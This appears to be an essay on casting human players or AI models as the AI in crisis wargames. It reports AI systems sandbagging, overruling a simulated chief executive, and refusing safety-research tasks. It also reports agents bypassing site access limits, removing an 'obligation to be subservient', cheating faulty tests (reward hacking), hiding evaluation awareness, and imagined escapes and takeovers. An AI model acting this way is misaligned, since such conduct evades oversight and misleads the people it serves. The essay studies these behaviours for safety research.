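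The games can't settle this, because the players brought their own beliefs to the role. People who attend AI safety exercises often worry that nobody can control a superintelligence, so the AIs they play may share that worry. The players would then again be reading human motives into the AI, though prudent ones instead of wicked ones. Still, the refusals show that misaligned goals don't automatically lead to an intelligence explosion, a point that a player intent on villainy could easily have overlooked.

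The reverse happened in a game where the Western AI was aligned but the other players didn't know it. Whenever Western governments tried to get it to use its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, its player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

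Whether their alarm was reasonable depends on how often each kind of AI would openly refuse. Suppose that half of all AIs are misaligned, and that 20% of the misaligned ones and 10% of the aligned ones would refuse. A refusal raises the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to 67%, so players who shut it down would still destroy an aligned AI one time in three. But a scheming AI has good reason to hide its sandbagging. If only 5% of misaligned AIs would refuse openly, the same refusal lowers the chance of misalignment to 33%. The horrified players were in effect assuming that only misaligned AIs disobey, and that they do so openly.

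Anthropic's researchers have recorded well-meaning disobedience in a real model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test in which a fictional version of Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and kept doing so after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. An aligned-sounding AI that overrules its boss is therefore not just a player's invention. However, the researchers deliberately constructed this scenario, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real use.

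### One villain or many copies

A single player naturally gives the AI a single personality, and written scenarios often do the same. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), several companies have rival AIs, but each model acts as one character with one set of goals, however many copies are running. When Agent-4 lets Chinese spies steal its weights, it gains an ally in the leading Chinese model, Deep-1. The two then form a new entity through something like a corporate merger, made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both.

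The reader who expected thousands or millions of separate AIs, rather than the few factions in "Optimal China", was reasoning from how AI works now. Today, an AI's goals come largely from its system prompt and the software around it, while its training mostly limits how it pursues them. If this continues, copies with identical weights will have different goals because different people will give them different instructions. They will also be about equally intelligent, so none will stand out as the AI to play.

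Kokotajlo replied that five factions held about 90% of the power in the game. The AI copies in OpenAI's data centres, for example, had essentially the same system prompt, or a few variants designed to work together towards the company's goals. He therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or give warnings.

A standard way to count unequal factions is to square each one's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If one faction holds half the computing power and four others hold 10% each, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.01), or about 3.4. Dividing the remaining 10% among a million factions barely changes this, so with shares like these, a few players could represent most of the power.

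The calculation assumes that each faction is united, which is the point in dispute. A company's internal copies may all work towards its goals, but the copies it rents out serve customers who want different things. In one phase of the game, a company kept the most advanced model to itself, and that AI had nearly half the world's computing power. In another, the public had access to frontier AIs too. The publicly available AIs didn't change the outcome, but Kokotajlo thought they could have if governments had agreed on a pause. The best number of players may therefore depend on whether companies are selling their best models or keeping them.

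Experiments with existing models support the idea that incompatible instructions can bring copies of the same AI into conflict. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), describes an experiment in which three Claude agents were given incompatible instructions for the same software project and ended up in conflict. A player who portrays all copies of Claude as natural allies would miss this possibility.

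The confusion among testers of *The Endgame* suggests that the number of AIs matters less than whether everyone knows what the AI player represents. A player could represent a company's internal copies as one faction and let the referee handle the rest, as long as the organisers explain this at the start.

### The AI as a passive tool

A player can also go wrong by doing too little. Someone who is used to chatbots may wait for the others to ask a question, answer it and wait again. The people who posed as bots in *Human or Not?* similarly imagined an assistant with no opinions of its own. In a crisis game, an AI played this way only provides information when the president occasionally asks for it.

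A player who waits for questions portrays an AI less active than systems that already existed in 2026. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. In other tests, Anthropic found models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

Players who draw aligned goals may do this because it is easy to mistake an aligned AI for an obedient one and think the role gives them nothing to do. But such a player can do a lot, as the AI that announced its sandbagging shows. An aligned AI might also warn one government about another, or ask for a decision in writing before it carries out an order.

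### What AI agents did in 2026

By late 2026, players could draw on more than imagination, because companies had begun to publish accounts of their agents' misconduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

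OpenAI published similar accounts. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". Anthropic's experience with Claude's talk of simulations is a reason not to infer a sinister motive from an AI's words alone. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had rated two further incidents critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

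These agents differ from the usual AI character mainly in having no grand plan. Anthropic assessed the four break-ins and found that each involved a single copy pursuing its assigned task. It found no coordination, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. The harm came from agents that kept going when they met an obstacle. A player could portray this quite easily by taking an ordinary assignment, such as winning a contract, and looking for another way whenever somebody says no.

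Other incidents involved many agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that attacked systems using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the others.

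*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how misconduct spreads through crowds of agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents that worked alone cheated by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

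In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer caught and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

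These results count against portraying many copies of an AI as a single mind. Most of the agents were the same model with the same instructions, yet they behaved very differently depending on what they had seen. Treating copies as independent would also be wrong, because cheating spread until many of the agents behaved alike, without any leader or secret agreement. Honest agents could limit the cheating by posting warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents in the networks cheated when the honest ones posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. A referee could include this in a game by letting a bad habit spread from one AI faction to its neighbours unless somebody warns them in time.

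The experiments covered a narrow set of situations. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, most experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A player who gave every AI the same weakness would be exaggerating.

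### From today's agents to stronger ones

Published incidents are a biased sample because they include only misconduct that somebody noticed. Clumsy agents are easier to catch than careful ones, and even some critical cases went unnoticed for months. If an agent had kept a long-term plan hidden, the plan would not appear in the record.

There is also little reason to assume that far stronger systems will have the same goals as today's. Today's agents may lack long-term goals because training doesn't produce them, or because such goals only appear in more capable systems. The evidence so far would look the same either way. A harmless habit could also become dangerous as ability grows. An agent that gets around a website's fee today might, with the same motives, get around a government's veto if it were able to.

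An AI's character can change even between similar models. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what those rates mean for real situations, and it says that designing tests that reliably predict real behaviour is an unsolved problem. A game that starts from the 2026 incidents may therefore portray the next few models well, but by the final rounds, when the AI is superintelligent, the player has to guess at its character.

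### The case for a simple opponent

Organisers may still have good reasons to simplify the AI. *Rehearsing the Future* defends tabletop exercises as practice in making judgements under time pressure, and as a way for people to play both adversaries and allies. To learn from practice, players need to see how their decisions led to the result. They can work out afterwards which decision let the AI escape if they understand its goal, but if it acts on a complicated mix of inhuman drives, a defeat may seem arbitrary and they may learn nothing from it.

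Simplification also makes comparisons easier. The main differences between the scenario with rival AIs and *AI 2027* are that the leading American company has close competitors and that Agent-4 fights back when its makers try to shut it down. The AI Futures Project kept the timeline the same because changing too much at once would have made the analysis less clear. Similarly, organisers who keep the AI's character constant can see what difference a better-prepared government makes.

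This defence works best when the lesson is about the human players. A crudely villainous AI is good enough for testing whether two ministries can share information during a cyberattack, but it is poor practice for recognising a misaligned AI, because players will learn to look for open hostility. The companies in "Optimal China" made that mistake when they tested for flagrant misconduct and missed an AI that was politely gathering power.

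Organisers can keep the AI understandable without making it a villain by giving it two clear goals that sometimes conflict, hiding these from the other players and revealing them at the end. In the game with the sandbagging AI, the other players learned only at the end that the AI they had feared was an ally.

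## Letting an AI system play the AI

A person playing an AI has to guess at its character, write at human speed and pretend to be thousands of copies. One way to avoid these problems is to have an existing AI system play the part, since it can write a page in seconds and run as thousands of copies at once. It may also think in ways that no human actor would come up with.

When an AI system plays the AI, it can actually use some abilities that a referee would have to grant to a human player. For example, AI systems are already more persuasive than experts in typed conversation, so the person playing a minister can read the AI's message and decide whether it is convincing, without a referee's ruling.

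The lower-bound argument also suits a current model better than a human player in one respect, because the model, like the stronger AI it represents, has no face, old friendships or legal standing to help it win.

A current AI system is also a stand-in, and like a person, it can't consistently match the moves of a much smarter system. Its unusual habits of thought don't solve this problem. AlphaGo's strange 37th move was worth studying because the program was already better at Go than anyone alive, whereas a language model that does something strange in a simulated political crisis may just have misread the situation.

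### Models in the roles of officials

Most experiments so far have put models in human roles. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The people and the models played separately, but all advised the US President in the same fictional crisis, in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. For each simulated team, a single model wrote a discussion among six advisers and then chose their actions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

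GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when told that they had to argue their way to a decision. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony" and expected better models to reduce it.

The researchers also described all the advisers on some teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. This result matters more for anyone who wants a model to play an AI with assigned goals, because a model that ignores such a description might also ignore a card telling it that it is misaligned. The models did choose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a discussion first than when they stated the team's decision directly,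 although this detail ought not to matter.

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University that adapted a scenario from the same Stanford wargaming group. In December 2023, a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 each managed a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Staff members played China and responded to each committee separately. The people threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and sent escorts with ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm things down. China backed down against the people but attacked two Taiwanese island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, when playing against GPT-4.

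This seems to contradict Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than experts. But this was one game, the people playing China were American, and they heard some of the human committee's conversations. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, and late in the game it began to signal a willingness to escalate, for reasons nobody could establish. The most useful finding is probably the more modest one that GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, which the human committee had not considered. The committee's members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas. A model playing the AI might similarly think of some things that a hurried player misses, such as the backdoor that nobody thought of in the AI Futures games.

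### What cheap repetition can settle

A game for a dozen people takes an afternoon to play and weeks to arrange, so organisers rarely run enough games to estimate how often a given outcome occurs. AI models can play one game after another without that scheduling. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* presents grim, a tool its developers are building to let organisations explore many more catastrophes than human games allow.

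In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Across the 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

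The results depended heavily on whether the games had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. An AI crisis game usually ends after a fixed number of rounds, so whether the model knows how many are left could change what kind of AI it appears to be.

No model in Payne's games chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute, but the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that this objective caused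 the escalation, but they ran each version of the game only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu.

More runs would give a better estimate of how often nuclear weapons are used. After three runs in a row without nuclear use, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After 300, the limit would be about 1%, but playing that many games with human players would take years.

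However, a limit of 1% would apply only to that model with those instructions. Eighty teams simulated by one model may be closer to the same team playing 80 times than to 80 teams of experts, which contain hundreds of people with different careers and temperaments. This is especially likely if describing the simulated team members as pacifists or sociopaths makes no difference. Organisers who want variety have to change the model and the scenario as well as rerun the simulation.

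Repeating the game also takes much more time when people take part. Suppose a model plays the AI-box game against human gatekeepers and would win 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one win, the organisers would need about 300 games, or 600 hours of gatekeepers' time at two hours each. This would still be worth doing. There would be no person playing the AI who might object to publishing the logs, and organisers could announce the whole series in advance, which would remove two of the main weaknesses of the existing record. If they replaced the gatekeepers with models too, they could finish in a day, but the results would be about model gatekeepers rather than human ones.

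### When models play every part

An open-source simulation of the race to build advanced AI replaces all the human players with AI models. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each play the company that developed them. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three models check the proposed actions, score how well aligned each company's behaviour is, and update the two governments' values.

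After dozens of three-year runs, the developers noticed that the companies' strategies depended strongly on the scoring. The models gathered computing power and capital when the score gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint and sent more honest messages when it gave more weight to alignment. The model playing DeepSeek repeatedly made its company more open and democratic than its assigned values implied, and the developers don't know why. They also made the players truthful about their actions, so the simulation could not yet show a company deceiving its rivals.

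These models were playing companies, which consist mostly of people, so even Claude playing Anthropic was not playing an AI. But the simulation illustrates a risk for games about misaligned AI, because models from the same few families both made the moves and judged them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in such games a model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. If a model playing the AI proposes a clever-sounding hack and a model with similar training accepts it, the game has tested only whether the two share the same ideas about hacking. Matlin concludes that nobody should base policy on these games without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now the games are best used to stress-test the models themselves.

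*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Snow Globe, a system that lets people, models or a mixture of both handle any stage of a game, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its first trials was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident.

### The simulated Russia

Wolfe's evaluation of a NATO game is the most careful check of a model in an adversary's role. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from twelve allied countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. The model's long prompt included instructions to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, and to issue one national decision per turn. The game master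 checked these decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The model was a difficult opponent for the allies. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Some attachés also said the model's fast replies kept them under constant pressure.

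Four outside specialists on Russia then reviewed its play alongside the attachés. Many of the reviewers recognised the deniable, ambiguous pressure as Russian, but the specialists found the character behind it too reasonable. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons and never did anything out of proportion. Its plans also ran without the corruption, shortages and garbled reports that hamper real Russian operations. Once it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no apparent Russian aim. It also made factual mistakes. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty it cited as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" provides for no such zone.

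Wolfe traced several of these faults to the prompt. It penalised escalation, which rewarded caution, and it described Russia as a set of institutions without giving the model guidance on how Vladimir Putin takes risks. It also did not treat Russian military intelligence as a separate body. The designers can correct these faults in the next version, and the same specialists can judge whether it is better.

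Even so, the specialists were judging only whether the model's decisions were plausible. No real Russian government has faced this particular crisis, so nobody can compare those decisions with real ones, and Wolfe accepts that validating such behaviour is inherently difficult. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical and argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. This is a good objection to having a model play Putin, but not to having one play an AI, because organisers want to remove human weirdness from that role.

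### Nobody can review a superintelligence

The specialists knew what was missing from the simulated Russia because they had spent careers watching the real one, but nobody has watched a superhuman AI run a political campaign. AI safety researchers reviewing a model's performance would be comparing it with their own expectations, and players with similar expectations already shape the human games. Payne thinks simulations like his are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and there are no known patterns of superhuman AI reasoning to use in the same way.

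Organisers could still check parts of the performance. If the model's plan involves breaking into a server, they can give it a copy of the server in a sealed test environment and see whether it succeeds. If the plan involves persuading an official, the model can make its case to one. These checks require specialists in computer security or diplomacy, who do exist, and they make the model demonstrate an ability that the organisers would otherwise grant it. They don't show whether a stronger system would choose the same plan.

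A bolder check would test the method on AI systems whose behaviour is already known. Organisers could ask a model from 2025 to play an agent from late 2026, without access to anything written since, and compare its moves with the incidents companies have reported. If it played an agent that keeps working around obstacles without any grand plan, it would have portrayed something more advanced than itself reasonably well. Organisers would have reason to distrust its portrayal of anything stronger if it instead played an agent secretly planning world domination. However, the test covers only about a year of progress, and the step to superintelligence may be much larger and of a different kind.

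### Refusing the part

A human volunteer who agrees to play a villain normally does so, but an AI system may refuse. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a request to plan a takeover can look like one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game between two fictional countries competing for a resource called "oranium".

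Models will therefore often cooperate in a game, but organisers can't count on it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that two Claude models often refused tasks related to safety research, even though the purpose was presumably harmless. A game about a misaligned AI has a similar purpose and vocabulary.

A model that accepts the part but plays it gently is a worse problem than one that openly refuses, because refusal is easy to notice. After the George Mason game, members of the human committee guessed that built-in guardrails might explain GPT-4's caution, but the experiment couldn't separate this from the effects of the prompt or the training data. Similarly, if a model playing a misaligned AI lets a government shut it down, organisers would struggle to tell whether the AI was beaten or the model was unwilling to win. A developer could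 supply a version that refuses less, but its character would differ from that of the systems people use, and similarity to those systems was part of the reason for casting a model.

### Repeating the stories

Models learn from text, and much of what people have written about powerful AI is fiction in which it turns on its makers. A model asked to play a misaligned AI may produce that character because it is the most familiar one. A human player may also borrow a plot from a film, but a model has learned from far more plots. Its training data may also include *AI 2027* and accounts of games based on it. If the model then plays Agent-4 much as the scenario describes, that is not further evidence for the scenario.

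The argument about nuclear escalation is similar. League and Dawson quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame models' escalation on training text that is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy but has relatively little about how crises calm down. League and Dawson's own games suggest that the cause is the objective the models were given. The models had the same training in all three versions of the game, so they should have escalated in all three if the text were the whole explanation. But the two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on the escalatory material in its training text.

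Experimenters could separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. In the "oranium" study, every model reached the tenth round with the same history, so any difference in a model's choice there came from the language of the prompt. Organisers of AI games could similarly change only the story, describing the central character as an AI facing shutdown in half the games and as a company facing closure in the other half, with the same resources and options. If only the AI lies and copies itself abroad, the word "AI" probably explains much of the difference.

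The portrayal would still have some value after such a result, because a real system trained on the same stories might also act on them. But the forecast would then depend on the training data, which developers can change.

### Knowing that it is a game

Models also often recognise a test, which makes it harder to learn how they would behave in a real crisis. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed nearly every case. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this more often, in 11% of interactions. The UK AI Security Institute's later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

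Organisers of a crisis game tell the model in the prompt that it is playing a game, so it doesn't have to work that out. This is fine if they only want a capable opponent, since chess engines play very well without information about anything outside the game. It becomes a problem if they use the model's choices to predict what it would do with real power. The model may behave better than it otherwise would if it expects its developer to read the log, or worse if it believes nothing is at stake, as Claude did when it attacked real computers while describing them as a simulation.

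A model's moves in a role-playing game don't show how it would behave outside the game. If the dice assign it a misaligned goal, as in Adler's game, and it takes over the world, it has only followed its instructions, as an obedient model would. A peaceful game doesn't reveal the model's motives either, because a model with hidden aims might deliberately play badly when safety researchers are watching it attempt a takeover. A model's losses are therefore even harder to interpret than a person's, since a person who loses was usually trying to win.

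The model's written reasoning doesn't solve this. In the NATO game, the explanations tended to describe what a move achieved instead of why the model had preferred it to the alternatives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined three families of open-weight models as they played games with hidden information. The models' internal representations of the situation were substantially more accurate than what they reported in words. Those internal beliefs also drifted over long interactions, so a model that plays a coherent AI in the first round may have lost track of the situation by the eighth. Payne's 780,000 words record in detail how models write about strategy, but they are less certain evidence of why the models chose as they did.

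### A standard opponent

Most of these doubts matter less for one use the AI Futures Project has in mind. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes a plan for an online version of the project's exercise in which language models could play the other characters, so that nobody would have to run the game. The project aimed to eventually have millions of people play through the arrival of advanced AI. One reader urged the team to allow any mix of people and models from the start, because a single-player design would be hard to change later.

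People who play to understand the situation need an AI that is believable and responds to what they do. A current model can probably manage this, and its faults may be no worse than a tired volunteer's. The larger gain would be for research on the human players. Adler could play the AI once in an afternoon, and the next group would face either someone else or Adler with the experience of the first game. One version of a model, with the same goals and instructions, could play against a thousand different people in the role of president. Organisers could then see which of the presidents' decisions made the most difference against that opponent. They would need to keep a copy of the model, because companies regularly replace theirs.
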